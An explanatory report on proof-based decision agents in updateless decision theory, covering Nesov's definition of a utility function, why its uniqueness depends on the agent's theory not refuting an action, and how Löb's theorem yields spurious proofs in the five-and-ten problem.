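# Can a formal agent prove that its own utility function is unique?

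## What does it mean for a formal agent to reason about its own utility function?

A proof-based agent is an idealised decision-maker that chooses an action by searching for formal proofs of what each possible action would lead to. Vladimir Slepnev, Vladimir Nesov and other contributors to the internet forum Less Wrong described the first such agents in 2010 and 2011. They wanted an exact model of updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai had proposed on the forum in 2009. In these models, the agent is a computer program, and the world is another program that returns a utility, a number measuring how well things turn out. The agent has to derive a table of each action's utility from the text of the two programs, rather than being given one, and this table is its utility function.

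This raises the question of whether the agent's theory might prove two different utilities for the same action. The question does not come up for a utility function someone simply writes down. Given a suitable decision rule and a theory that proves only truths, no action has two provable utilities. But the agent's theory cannot prove this, because the proof would also yield a proof of the theory's own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency.

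### Two programs without inputs

The agent is a program, A(), and the world is a program, U(). Neither takes any input, hence the empty brackets, and neither uses randomness. A() returns an action, coded as a number. U() returns the utility and may run A() to compute it. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, set up decision problems in this form, using the example of Newcomb's problem (Nozick, 1969), a standard test case in decision theory.

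In Newcomb's problem a predictor who makes no mistakes has prepared two boxes for a player. Box 1 holds 1,000. Box 2 holds 1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the player would take box 2 alone, and otherwise it holds nothing. Let action 1 be taking box 2 only, and action 2 taking both boxes. As a program:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    if A() == 1:
        box2 = 1000000
    else:
        box2 = 0

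    if A() == 1:
        return box2
    else:
        return box1 + box2
```

The program runs A() twice, first to represent the prediction and then to represent the choice. Since A() has no inputs and no randomness, both runs return the same value, which is all that "a predictor who makes no mistakes" means here.

If A()=1, the first test in this code succeeds and box 2 holds 1,000,000. The second test also succeeds, so U() returns the contents of box 2, and U()=1,000,000. If A()=2, both tests fail and box 2 is empty, so U()=1,000. The other two totals, 1,001,000 and 0, would require the two runs of A() to return different values. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, points out that the derivation uses only the source code of U(), not that of A().

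The agent reasons from sentences of the form "if A()=a then U()=u", which we call consequence statements. The "if" is the material conditional of logic, so a consequence statement is true whenever A()=a is false, regardless of the value of u.

The same method covers other problems, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 to a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Both moves are the value of A(), so one copy cannot defect while the other cooperates, and the code yields 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

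To use any of this, A() needs access to the source code of U() and also to its own, since U() contains A(). A() can get its own source code through a technique called quining, which avoids having to store a complete copy of the program inside itself. The programmer writes the program with a gap in it, stores the gapped text as data inside the program, and makes the program's first step fill the gap with a quoted copy of that data. The result is the full text of the running program, including the step that filled the gap. Soares and Fallenstein cite a fixed-point theorem from the theory of computation to show that this is possible in general. According to *Identity and quining in UDT*, the usual definition of updateless decision theory relies on quining because the agent must work out which parts of the world its decisions affect.

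### How can an agent influence a constant?

U() takes no inputs, so its output is a constant, either 1,000,000 or 1,000, determined by its code. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) argues that the calls to A() are not inputs that could take different actions as values, because replacing each call with the full text of A() leaves one long program in which no element is a control variable.

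He sharpens the point by changing the predictor. Suppose the first test in U() calls another program, P(), instead of A(). P() always returns what A() returns, but its code looks nothing like A()'s. A naive agent might replace its own name in U() with each possible action in turn and compute the result. This would change only the second test. If P() returns 1, the agent would compute 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,001,000 for action 2. If P() returns 2, it would compute 0 and 1,000.

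Either way, action 2 yields 1,000 more, so the agent would take both boxes. P() would then also return 2, and the agent would end up with 1,000. An agent that searches for proofs avoids this mistake if its theory can prove that P() and A() have the same output, because it can then prove the two consequence statements as before. The agent has to discover how the utility depends on its action. Nesov notes that the call to A() in the second test could also be replaced with equivalent code written differently, and then the agent's own code would appear nowhere in the world program.

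Nesov explains how an agent can influence the value of U() even though the code already determines it. The agent usually cannot infer that value before it acts. It also usually cannot infer whether statements about its own action, such as A()=1, are true, yet it makes them true or false by what it returns. If it has proved that A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 and then returns 1, A()=1 is true, and therefore so is U()=1,000,000. Nesov calls this ambient control, and he calls such implications "moral arguments" because proving them gives the agent grounds to act.

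Slepnev gives a simpler way to see this in the discussion of his 2010 post. Someone outside the problem can write several versions of A(), put each into U(), and compare the results, even though each combined program has only one possible output. In Newcomb's problem, every version that returns 1 earns 1,000,000 and every version that returns 2 earns 1,000.

### Proof, consistency and soundness

The agent searches for proofs in a formal system, or theory, S. A theory has axioms and rules of inference that are explicit enough for a machine to check. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last sentence is the theorem. S ⊢ φ means that S proves the sentence φ. The usual choice for S is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for adding and multiplying natural numbers, together with the principle of induction.

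Numbers can code finite strings of symbols, including proofs and program runs, so arithmetic can express statements about both. In the discussion under *Notion of preference in ambient control*, the sequel to his first post, Nesov explains how this works for the agent. For a program without inputs that halts, there is a formula with one free variable that even a very weak arithmetic can prove for the number the program returns and refute for every other number. "A()=1" abbreviates that formula with 1 substituted for the variable. So if an ordinary program A() halts and returns 1, PA proves A()=1, in effect by retracing the run step by step.

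The same coding lets arithmetic express provability through the sentence □φ, which states that S proves φ. Unlike S ⊢ φ, □φ is a sentence that S itself can prove, refute or leave open. A() acts on what it finds S to prove, so S has to reason about its own theorems to predict A().

A theory S is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* give two equivalent conditions. One is that S does not prove ⊥, a fixed absurdity such as 0≠0, and the other is that there is at least one sentence S does not prove. The arithmetical sentence for consistency, Con(S), expresses the first condition as ¬□⊥.

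The last condition works because every statement follows from a contradiction. φ implies "φ or ψ" for any ψ, and "φ or ψ" together with ¬φ implies ψ. The same reasoning applies to suppositions. If S proves A()≠2, then supposing A()=2 gives a contradiction, so S proves "if A()=2 then U()=u" for every number u. This is how spurious proofs arise. They are valid, but the consequence statements they prove hold only because the agent does not take the action.

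Soundness is stronger than consistency. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. A sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory may prove falsehoods. Soundness is also harder to express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that no single sentence in the language of S can state it, because S has no formula that defines truth for its own sentences. Logicians instead use a scheme with one instance, □φ → φ ("if S proves φ, then φ"), for each sentence φ.

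### Slepnev's agent of 2010

Slepnev's 2010 agent searches through proofs in its theory up to a fixed maximum length and collects every consequence statement it finds. It then returns the action named in the statement with the highest utility. In Newcomb's problem, the proofs for both actions are short, so with any reasonable limit the agent finds a utility of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and it takes action 1.

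Slepnev called the reason this works "very weird". An agent that returns 1 has used a statement about action 2 whose first half is false, and in principle it could have found other such statements. Suppose it found a proof that action 2 yields a billion, and found nothing better. It would then return 2. That run can be verified in PA, so PA would prove A()=2 and therefore U()=1,000,000,000. But PA also proves that action 2 yields 1,000, so PA would be inconsistent. The agent always makes the first half of the winning statement true by acting on it. If PA is consistent, that statement therefore gives the real value of U(), which in this problem can only be 1,000,000.

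So the agent compares several actions, although it is deterministic, has its full source code and will take only one of them. Slepnev proposed that an action the agent "could" take is one it can reason about in this way. Words like "imagines" and "chooses", which he put in scare quotes, are shorthand for steps in a computation.

Later versions search for proofs differently. Benson-Tilsen (2014) has the agent prove a consequence statement for every action before comparing the actions. The version in Soares and Fallenstein goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each, looks for an option that provably leads to it, returning the first it finds. Both assume an idealised device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle, so the agent doesn't search forever for a proof that does not exist. Soares and Fallenstein defend this assumption by saying that they are defining the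 best choice, not proposing a practical algorithm.

Slepnev's 2011 post had already made this change, because he had become dissatisfied with the limit on proof length. He called the limit a "magic constant" because the programmer has to pick it and nothing in the world program determines what it should be. His new agent consults a provability oracle, which correctly answers whether S proves a given sentence. The agent also follows the chicken rule, which requires it to take any action that S proves it will not take.

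### What a theory cannot prove about itself

The argument for the 2010 agent relied on the consistency of PA, which people who study these agents are usually willing to assume. The agent, however, can rely only on its own theory, and two theorems of logic limit what that theory can prove.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory S that has machine-recognisable axioms and contains enough arithmetic, such as PA. If S is consistent, it cannot prove Con(S), the statement that S is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the often overlooked caution that the theorem concerns only proof within S, and leaves open that another theory proves Con(S) or that mathematicians have good reasons to believe it. Even a proof of Con(S) within S would offer little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

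Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but not sound, assuming PA is consistent. The theory is PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), which falsely states that PA is inconsistent, so the theory is unsound. But if it contained a contradiction, PA would refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if S ⊢ □φ → φ, then S ⊢ φ. The formula □φ → φ, "if S proves φ, then φ", is an instance of the soundness scheme for S. S therefore proves such an instance only when it also proves φ itself. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is the absurdity ⊥. Because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write Con(S), a theory that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥.

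### One utility per action

Economists and decision theorists have a well-known result about the uniqueness of utility functions, but it addresses a different question from this report's. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences among outcomes and lotteries over outcomes. For example, an agent might choose between a sure 1,000 and a lottery that pays 1,000,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The agent prefers the lottery when p is 1 and the sure 1,000 when p is 0, so, as the textbook section *Preferences and Utility* explains, its preference must flip somewhere in between. If it flips at 0.01, and we assign utility 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning 1,000,000, then winning 1,000 has utility 0.01.

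The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all three numbers by 100 and adding 7 gives utilities of 7, 8 and 107, which describe the same preferences. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a utility function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If u represents the preferences, so does αu + β for any positive α and any β, and no other function does.

For a proof-based agent, the world program fixes the scale of utility. U() returns 1,000,000 or 1,000, and rescaling these numbers would make it a different program. But the number that the theory S assigns to an action may not be unique. Here, the utility of action a is unique if there is exactly one number u for which S ⊢ A()=a → U()=u.

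The definition has to require proof, because truth alone would be too weak a condition. If the agent returns 1, the sentence "if A()=2 then U()=u" is true for every u, because A() does not equal 2. In Newcomb's problem, the sentence is then true for u = 1,000, for u = a billion and for every other number. Whether the agent's theory proves it only for 1,000 depends on how much the theory can prove about A().

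## In what sense is the agent's utility function unique?

In 2010 Nesov defined what a utility function is for a proof-based agent and argued that an agent can have only one. Every step of the argument is valid, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks. If two utility functions disagree about an action, it follows only that the agent does not take that action, which may be true.

### Nesov's definition

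A utility function, in Nesov's sense, is a function F that meets two conditions. First, the agent proves F(A())=U(), which means that F gives the resulting utility when applied to whatever action the agent takes. Second, for each possible action X, the agent can prove F(X)=Z for some possible utility Z.

The possible actions and possible utilities are expressions that the agent recognises by their exact text. In Newcomb's problem, the possible actions are the numerals 1 and 2. "A()" denotes the same number as one of those numerals, but it is not a possible action because the agent cannot carry out the instruction "do A()". Nesov gives the example of an agent that pulls the second lever when it reads "2+2" or "5", but does not recognise "4" as an instruction.

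For Newcomb's problem, let F(1)=1,000,000 and F(2)=1,000. F meets the second condition because its definition states its values. For the first condition, the agent can use its two consequence statements: if A()=1, then U()=F(1), and if A()=2, then U()=F(2). If S also proves that A() returns either 1 or 2, the agent can prove that F(A())=U() without knowing which value A() returns.

F contains the same information as the agent's consequence statements. Suppose A()=2. Then F(A())=U() becomes F(2)=U(), and since F(2)=1,000, U()=1,000. This proves "if A()=2 then U()=1,000", and the same steps work for any other possible action.

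A function can cover more actions than the agent could consider one by one. Suppose the agent may return any number up to a million, and U() returns the square of that number. Proving a separate consequence statement for each number would take a million proofs. With F(x)=x², the agent needs only one proof, that F(A())=U(), and can then look for the number that maximises F. Nesov suggests viewing decisions in general this way, as a search for F followed by maximisation.

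Without the second condition, the definition would allow a useless function. Let C be the function that returns U() whatever its input. Then C(A())=U() is true by definition, so C meets the first condition. But all the agent can learn from C about action 2 is that C(2)=U(), when it is trying to work out how U() depends on its action. The expression "U()" is not itself a possible utility, so to meet the second condition the agent would have to prove that U() equals some particular number, and would then know the result of its decision before making it.

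Nesov's original wording allowed C. He later noted in the discussion that he had clarified the definition to exclude such constant functions, along with other pathological functions that would break uniqueness.

The revised definition excludes C only because it refers to what *the agent* proves. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then A() and U() both halt, so S proves U()=1,000,000 and C(2)=1,000,000. If we replaced "the agent proves" with "S proves" throughout the definition, C would be a utility function, and it would assign 1,000,000 to action 2, where F assigns 1,000.

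### The uniqueness argument

Suppose an agent has two utility functions, F and G, that disagree about action 2. Let F(2)=1,000 and G(2)=2,000. Nesov's argument, with each step written out, runs as follows:

1. By the first condition, S proves F(A())=U() and G(A())=U().
2. Suppose A()=2. Then F(2)=U() and G(2)=U().
3. By the second condition, S proves F(2)=1,000 and G(2)=2,000. So, still supposing A()=2, U()=1,000 and U()=2,000.
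4. U() has only one value, and 1,000 is not 2,000. The supposition leads to a contradiction.

Nesov stops here and concludes that F and G must agree on every possible action. But we can also deny a supposition that leads to a contradiction, so S proves A()≠2.

If the agent takes action 1, then A()≠2 is true, so S has proved a true sentence about the agent and may be sound even though F and G coexist in it. The contradiction in step 4 follows from S plus the assumption A()=2. It would be a contradiction in S itself only if S also proved A()=2.

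If S is consistent, all of the agent's utility functions agree about the action it takes. If F and G disagreed about action 1, the same steps would prove A()≠1 in S. But S also proves A()=1, because the agent halts and returns 1, and a consistent theory cannot prove both. The functions must agree about any other action only if S does not prove that the agent won't take it.

The converse also holds because, as the previous section explained, S proves every utility for an action it refutes. So S proves two different utilities for an action exactly when it refutes that action. Utilities are therefore unique exactly when S refutes none of the agent's options.

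Nesov claims uniqueness only for possible actions, because the value of F at an impossible action is unconstrained. Suppose S proves that A() returns 1 or 2. Then S proves A()≠3, and F(3) can be any number, since F(A())=U() is still provable from the cases A()=1 and A()=2. This doesn't matter for 3, which is not on the agent's list of actions. But 2 is on the list, and if S proves A()≠2, F(2) is just as unconstrained.

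A month before he gave this definition, Nesov had made the same argument about a pair of consequence statements, one assigning action 2 a utility of 1,000 and the other 2,000. He wrote that the agent could use them to prove that A()=2 implies a contradiction, "which normally can't happen". A reader asked why not, since deriving a contradiction from a supposition is a standard way to disprove it. Nesov agreed that this would make A()=2 false, but objected that the agent could then prove any utility for action 2, which would break the algorithm.

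So the argument depends on the word "normally". It assumes that S will not refute a possible action, or at least that the agent will not come across the refutation. Neither assumption follows from the definition of a utility function.

### Three claims about one utility

"Each action has one utility" could mean that the world program U() returns a single number, that the agent finds at most one utility for each action before it acts, or that S proves at most one utility for each action, however long the proofs. These claims are easy to confuse, but they fare very differently in Newcomb's problem.

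U() trivially returns a single number. S can prove this without running the program, since the formula for "U()=u" can hold for at most one u.

Step 4 of the uniqueness argument relies on U() having only one value. If U() could equal both 1,000 and 2,000, the two consequence statements for action 2 would not conflict. But the single value of U() does not determine the table of utilities. Let G(1)=1,000,000 and G(2)=2,000. If the agent takes action 1, F(A())=U() and G(A())=U() are both true. F and G differ only on action 2, which the agent does not take, so the actual utility does not distinguish them.

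Nesov observes that the world program defines U() without showing how it depends on the action. Once the agent has proved its consequence statements, it can discard the world program, because these statements together with the definition of A() define U() equally well. In Newcomb's problem, for example, A()=1 and "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000" together give U()=1,000,000.

But this would work with any value for action 2. If we replaced the 1,000 in "if A()=2 then U()=1,000" with five billion, the statements would still define the same U(). As Nesov says, we can recognise a utility function by its value at the actual action alone, but the rest of it has to come from the definitions of the agent and the world.

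### What a finished run proves

The claim that S proves at most one utility for each action is the strongest of the three and is the previous section's definition of uniqueness. It fails for any ordinary program that halts and has more than one possible action.

Slepnev's 2010 agent returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, and the record of its finished run amounts to a proof in S that A()=1. S also proves that A() has only one value, so it proves A()≠2. The original proof of "if A()=2 then U()=1,000" is still valid, but because S proves A()≠2, it also proves "if A()=2 then U()=u" for every other number u, including a billion. For action 1, S proves only the utility 1,000,000, as long as S is consistent.

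None of this depends on a flaw in S or on how the agent chose. Every sentence in the derivation is true, including the promise of a billion, which is true because its "if" clause is false. An agent whose programmer had picked 1 arbitrarily would leave the same kind of record.

The post *A different angle on UDT* gives an example in which the record is almost empty. The agent has three options, Hi, Med and Low, for which the world program returns utilities of 3, 2 and 1. The agent's code simply returns Low. PA proves this immediately, so it refutes both Hi and Med. Low has a single provable utility, 1, while Hi and Med each have every number as a provable utility.

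The post then considers a separate program that reads descriptions of an agent and a world and tries to identify the agent's best option. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, starting with 3, and looks for an option that PA proves leads to each. PA proves that Hi leads to 3, which is what the world program returns for Hi. But PA also proves that Med leads to 3, because the agent does not choose Med. The program recommends whichever of the two it tries first, so it may recommend Med, for which the world program returns 2.

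This agent never searches for proofs, so someone else has to. Slepnev's agent does its own search, and it returns 1 without finding any of the extra utilities for action 2.

### Provable, and proved by the agent

Nesov explains why the agent does not run into them by distinguishing what is provable in the agent's theory from what the agent actually proves. A program could list all the theorems of S given unlimited time, but an agent has to stop and act. Nesov mentions several ways to make it stop, including a cap on the number of proof steps, a time limit, and a set of "sufficient" statements that end the search once the agent proves one of them. Whatever the method, the agent leaves some theorems unproved.

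As a result, an agent can work with inconsistent assumptions and never derive a contradiction from them. For an agent that takes action 1, S together with A()=2 is inconsistent, but the agent stops before it reaches the contradiction. All it has derived from A()=2 is that U()=1,000, which looks like an ordinary description of what would happen if it took both boxes. In Nesov's account, a possible world for such an agent is only the apparently consistent consequences of an action it will not take.

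The remaining claim, that the agent finds at most one utility for each action before it acts, therefore depends on where the search ends. A comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gives an argument that the claim holds for Slepnev's agent. Suppose the agent returns 1 and S is consistent. The agent cannot have found two utilities for action 1, since S proves A()=1 and would then prove that U() has two values. If it had found two utilities for action 2, it could have derived a contradiction from A()=2, and from this a utility for action 2 higher than 1,000,000. It would then have returned 2. Since it returned 1, it found only one utility for action 2.

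The argument needs a small qualification because combining two proofs makes a longer proof, and the agent has a limit on proof length. Suppose the limit is 1,000,000 symbols, the proof that action 2 yields 1,000 takes 2,000 symbols, and deriving a very high utility from two conflicting ones takes another 1,000 symbols. Any proof of a rival utility for action 2 must then be longer than 997,000 symbols. Otherwise, the agent could have derived the very high utility within the limit and would have acted on it.

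In the last 3,000 symbols before the limit, the argument no longer rules out a second utility for the same action. The agent could find one there, but it could not be higher than 1,000,000, or the agent would again have returned 2. So even if the agent found one, it would still make the right choice.

The same reasoning limits what the agent can prove about itself. A proof of A()=1 needs only a few more steps to prove A()≠2, and then an enormous utility for action 2. So the agent cannot find a proof of A()=1 unless the proof is so long that adding those steps would exceed the length limit. A commenter on Nesov's post observed that such an agent cannot prove its own action, "except possibly at the maximum proof length".

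A direct transcript of the run is far longer than that. If the agent writes its proofs in an alphabet of 20 symbols and checks every string up to the limit, the transcript includes more than 20^1,000,000 checks. A()=1 may have proofs much shorter than the transcript, but if S is consistent, none is much shorter than the limit.

Raising the limit does not let the agent find these proofs. The limit is part of the agent's code, so an agent with a higher limit is a different program that runs longer, and the same reasoning applies to it at the new limit. A second program, using the same theory S but with far more time, could find the proof that the first agent does not take action 2, and could then prove any utility for that action. So whether a search finds a second utility for action 2 depends on which program runs it and for how long, even when S, A() and U() stay the same.

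In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) accepts that a computable agent's decision is provable in its theory. He writes that the best one can hope for is that the agent does not find the proof before it decides. In 2010 he had argued that an agent that learns its action too early can no longer reason sensibly about the alternatives.

An agent could avoid finding two utilities for an action by stopping as soon as it had one for each, but its choice would then depend on the order in which it finds its proofs. Nesov imagines a contrived inference system that begins its list of theorems with "if A()=1 then U()=0" and "if A()=2 then U()=1,000". An agent that stops there returns 2, because 1,000 is more than 0. The first theorem is then true because its condition, A()=1, is false. The agent has made no logical error, but it gets 1,000 when it could have had 1,000,000.

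## What goes wrong when an agent reasons from an action it will not take?

Nesov's agent lost 999,000 because the first theorem listed by its contrived inference system was a spurious one about the better action. An agent with an ordinary theory can have the same problem, since some spurious proofs exist only because the agent would act on them.

Someone who knows exactly which move a chess program will make can still ask what would happen if it made a different one. A commenter gave this example under *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post about agents that predict themselves. The reply was that a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of its beliefs could not usefully ask this question, because supposing a different move would make its beliefs inconsistent, and it could then prove any statement.

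The theory S is in the position the reply describes whenever it refutes an action a, that is, proves that the agent will not take a. S then proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is u" for every u, so these statements no longer show what taking a would lead to. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) calls the truth of such a statement an accident, because it does not come from any relationship between the world and agents that take a.

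A() is a fixed program, so if it returns 1, there is no possible situation in which the same program returns 2, just as there is none in which 7 is even. Philosophers often analyse "what would happen if" by taking the possible situations where the supposition holds and considering those most similar to the actual one, but here there are none to consider. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call suppositions like this counterlogicals in *Embedded Agency* and point out that most accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover them.

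### Knowing the action or the outcome in advance

The problem stays hidden until the agent finds out what it will do. In 2010 Nesov gave two arguments that the problem has to stay hidden for an agent like Slepnev's of 2010. If such an agent knew its action or its utility before deciding, it could prove absurd claims about what the alternatives would yield.

Slepnev's agent can't prove its own action well within its limit. If it proved A()=2 with time left, it could also prove "if A()=1 then U()=100,000" and return 1, which would make S inconsistent.

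Knowing the utility causes the same problem, with one more step in the proof. Suppose the agent has proved U()=1,000 and then derives from the world program that action 1 yields 500. From A()=1, it can now derive both U()=1,000 and U()=500, and from that contradiction it can also derive U()=100,000. The agent therefore returns 1, which makes A()=1 true, so S proves that U() equals both 1,000 and 500. The argument works only if some action's derived utility differs from the known one. If every action led to 1,000, the agent could safely know its utility in advance.

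So if S is consistent, an agent of this kind has to reason from the definitions of its action and utility without first learning their values. Nesov noted in his previous post that most of the agent's consequence statements are vacuously true, but that the agent cannot prove which ones.

Philosophers had already been arguing for decades about whether a person can hold beliefs about what she will choose while she is deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn held in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own options, and Isaac Levi defended the view that deliberation crowds out prediction. One of their arguments treats a degree of belief as a willingness to bet at certain odds. A person can win a bet on her own choice by choosing accordingly, so whether she accepts it depends on what she stands to gain, and the odds don't measure her beliefs. They also argued that such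 probabilities would not help her choose. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. James Joyce replied the same year that Levi relied on a flawed account of how to measure belief. He argued that a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling and that she needs them to decide. Alan Hájek's 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* defended probabilities for one's own options. Nesov's arguments do not settle this dispute, since they concern proof, and someone who thinks she will probably take both boxes has not ruled out taking one.

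### The five-and-ten problem

In both of Nesov's arguments, the absurd promise is too high. The agent acts on it, which makes its "if" clause true, and the resulting contradiction shows that S was already inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore protects the agent from absurdly high false promises, but not from absurdly low ones. A low promise leads the agent to avoid the action, so the "if" clause stays false and no contradiction follows.

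The five-and-ten problem shows how this can happen. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant give it roughly this program:

```
def A():
    search the proofs of S, up to a fixed length,
    for one that proves
        "if A()=5 then U()=x, and if A()=10 then U()=y"
    where x and y are 0, 5 or 10, and x > y
    if there is one:
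        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def U():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
```

The agent looks for a proof that 5 dollars is the better choice, and takes 10 dollars if it finds none. If its search is long enough, it finds such a proof and takes 5 dollars, even though the world program just returns the value of the bill.

Let φ be the sentence "if A()=5 then U()=5, and if A()=10 then U()=0". The derivation runs as follows:

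1. Suppose S proves φ. The agent finds the proof, or another proof that 5 dollars is better, and returns 5.
2. Then A()=5, and the world program returns 5. The first half of φ is true.
3. Since A()=5, A()=10 is false. The second half of φ is true because its "if" clause is false. So φ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs, so S can reproduce them. S therefore proves □φ → φ.
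5. By Löb's theorem, S proves φ.
6. The agent finds a proof that 5 dollars is better, and takes 5 dollars.

Oddly, S proves φ even though the first four steps give no reason against taking the 10-dollar bill. They show only that φ would be true if S proved it, and Löb's theorem turns this into a proof of φ. The Open Logic Project's textbook has a simpler example, a sentence δ that in effect states only its own provability in S. S proves that δ is equivalent to □δ. One half of this equivalence is □δ → δ, so S proves δ by Löb's theorem.

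The agent's test also asks for something other than it seems to. The world program makes "if A()=10 then U()=10" easy to prove. S can therefore prove a lower utility for 10 dollars only if it also proves A()≠10. So when the agent searches for a proof that 5 dollars is better, it is really searching for a proof that it will not take 10 dollars, and if it finds one, it takes 5. (The chicken rule runs the same test and responds in the opposite way, by taking 10.)

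*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* illustrates the mistake with a more extreme choice. An agent can drink coffee, with a utility of 1, or kill itself, with a utility of −100. Its program is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink coffee. Because a proof that it will kill itself would make it do so, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. The post attributes the mistake to treating a proof that you will do something as a good reason to do it.

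For the agent with the two bills, S proves that taking 10 dollars has utility 10, that it has utility 0, and that it has every other utility. The agent may find the proof of 10 early in its search, since that proof is short. But it ignores this proof because its program acts only on proofs in which taking 5 dollars has the higher utility.

### What the derivation assumes

Step 1 treats "S proves φ" as implying "the agent finds a proof", but the agent stops searching at its limit. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length justifies the step when the limit is large enough, and a provability oracle removes the limit.

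The order of the proof search is a more serious problem. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making 5 dollars the response to a proof and 10 dollars the default. A fairer agent would stop at the first proof that assigns a utility to each bill and take the bill with the higher utility. Step 1 can fail for this agent, because if it finds a proof of the ordinary utilities, 5 and 10, before any proof of φ, it takes the 10 dollars even if φ is also provable.

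*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* turns this into a dilemma for the whole argument. To prove □φ → φ, S would have to prove that the agent finds no conflicting proof before it reaches φ, and it is hard to see how S could do this. If the agent instead searches only for φ, the derivation works, but the programmer has then ensured that the agent takes at most 5 dollars, so its poor result is unsurprising. A reply to the post says that the core of the problem, which does not depend on a particular program, is what the agent's reasoning would have been like if it had taken 5 dollars. The reply grants that a breakdown is "not at all inevitable", and that one usually has to change an agent's algorithm to cause one.

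The objection is right that provability alone does not determine what the agent finds first. Benson-Tilsen points out the same gap in a similar derivation, at the two steps that infer from a proof's existence that the agent finds it. These steps cannot always be valid, because the agent could then prove by the same method that it takes 10 dollars, and PA would be inconsistent. The steps require S to have information about the order of the agent's search.

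But this information can be ordinary. Benson-Tilsen's agent has a provability oracle and a list of possible utilities for each action. For each action, it uses the oracle to check the utilities in order and stores the first one that PA proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility. The agent has no built-in preference for 5 dollars. It does need a rule for breaking ties, but we can assume that rule favors 10 dollars.

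Suppose the list for 5 dollars starts with 5 and the list for 10 dollars starts with 0. If PA proved A()≠10, it would also prove "if A()=10 then U()=0", and the agent would store 0 for 10 dollars. It would store 5 for 5 dollars, because PA proves "if A()=5 then U()=5" from the world program. It would then take 5 dollars, so A()≠10 would be true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if A()≠10 is provable, then A()≠10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()≠10, so the agent takes 5 dollars.

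Now suppose both lists start with 0. If PA proved A()≠5, the agent would store 0 for 5 dollars and either 0 or 10 for 10 dollars. It would then take 10 dollars, using the tie rule if both values are 0, so A()≠5 would be true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()≠5. This time the agent takes the better bill, but the utility of 0 it stored for 5 dollars is just as spurious as before.

Benson-Tilsen proves that the action depends only on the first entry of each list and on the real utilities. If the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, there are nine combinations of first entries. The theorem implies that the agent takes 5 dollars in two of them, where the list for 10 dollars starts with 0 and the list for 5 dollars starts with 5 or 10. A programmer who ordered the lists for convenience would have no reason to expect the order to affect the agent's choice.

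### Slepnev's example of 2012

Slepnev removed the proof search from the agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. According to the post, Benya Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory, and others had asked for a formal example. A separate program, Q(), gives the agent a proof. The agent checks whether the proof is valid and shows that some action is best. If so, it takes that action; otherwise, it solves the problem by its own means. The world program returns 5 if the agent takes action 1, and 10 if it does anything else.

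Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it does not, the utility is at most 5". Q() searches all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then passes it to the agent. X and Q() refer to each other, which quining makes possible. If X has a proof, Q() finds it, the agent takes action 1, and the utility is 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its "if" clause is false. So if X is provable, it is true. The proof system can formalise this argument, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

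This example needs no assumption about which proof comes first, because Q() searches only for X. The agent rejects every invalid proof, but that doesn't protect it, because the proof of X is valid. Slepnev concludes that an agent cannot rely on just any source of valid proofs, since valid proofs can make it take arbitrary actions.

A programmer could hardly write Q() by accident. Slepnev was more worried about searches that go wrong without anyone intending it. Suppose the world program runs a long computation before it returns 10. An ordinary proof that action 2 is best has to follow this computation, which makes it much longer, while the spurious proof for action 1 can skip the computation and stays about the same length. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same search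 might correctly choose action 1, but because of the same kind of spurious proof.

### An error that no observation corrects

The agent that takes 5 dollars has made no logical mistake. The proof of φ is valid and φ is true, so S can be sound. But the agent has acted on a utility of 0 for the 10-dollar bill, which is wrong in the sense that matters for its choice, because if we replace A() with a program that returns 10, the world program returns 10.

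The agent cannot discover this by observation. It takes the 5-dollar bill and gets the 5 dollars it expected. It never takes the 10-dollar bill, so it never tests its belief about what would happen if it did. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines a spurious counterfactual as an evaluation of an action that is too low and is provable only because it is self-fulfilling.

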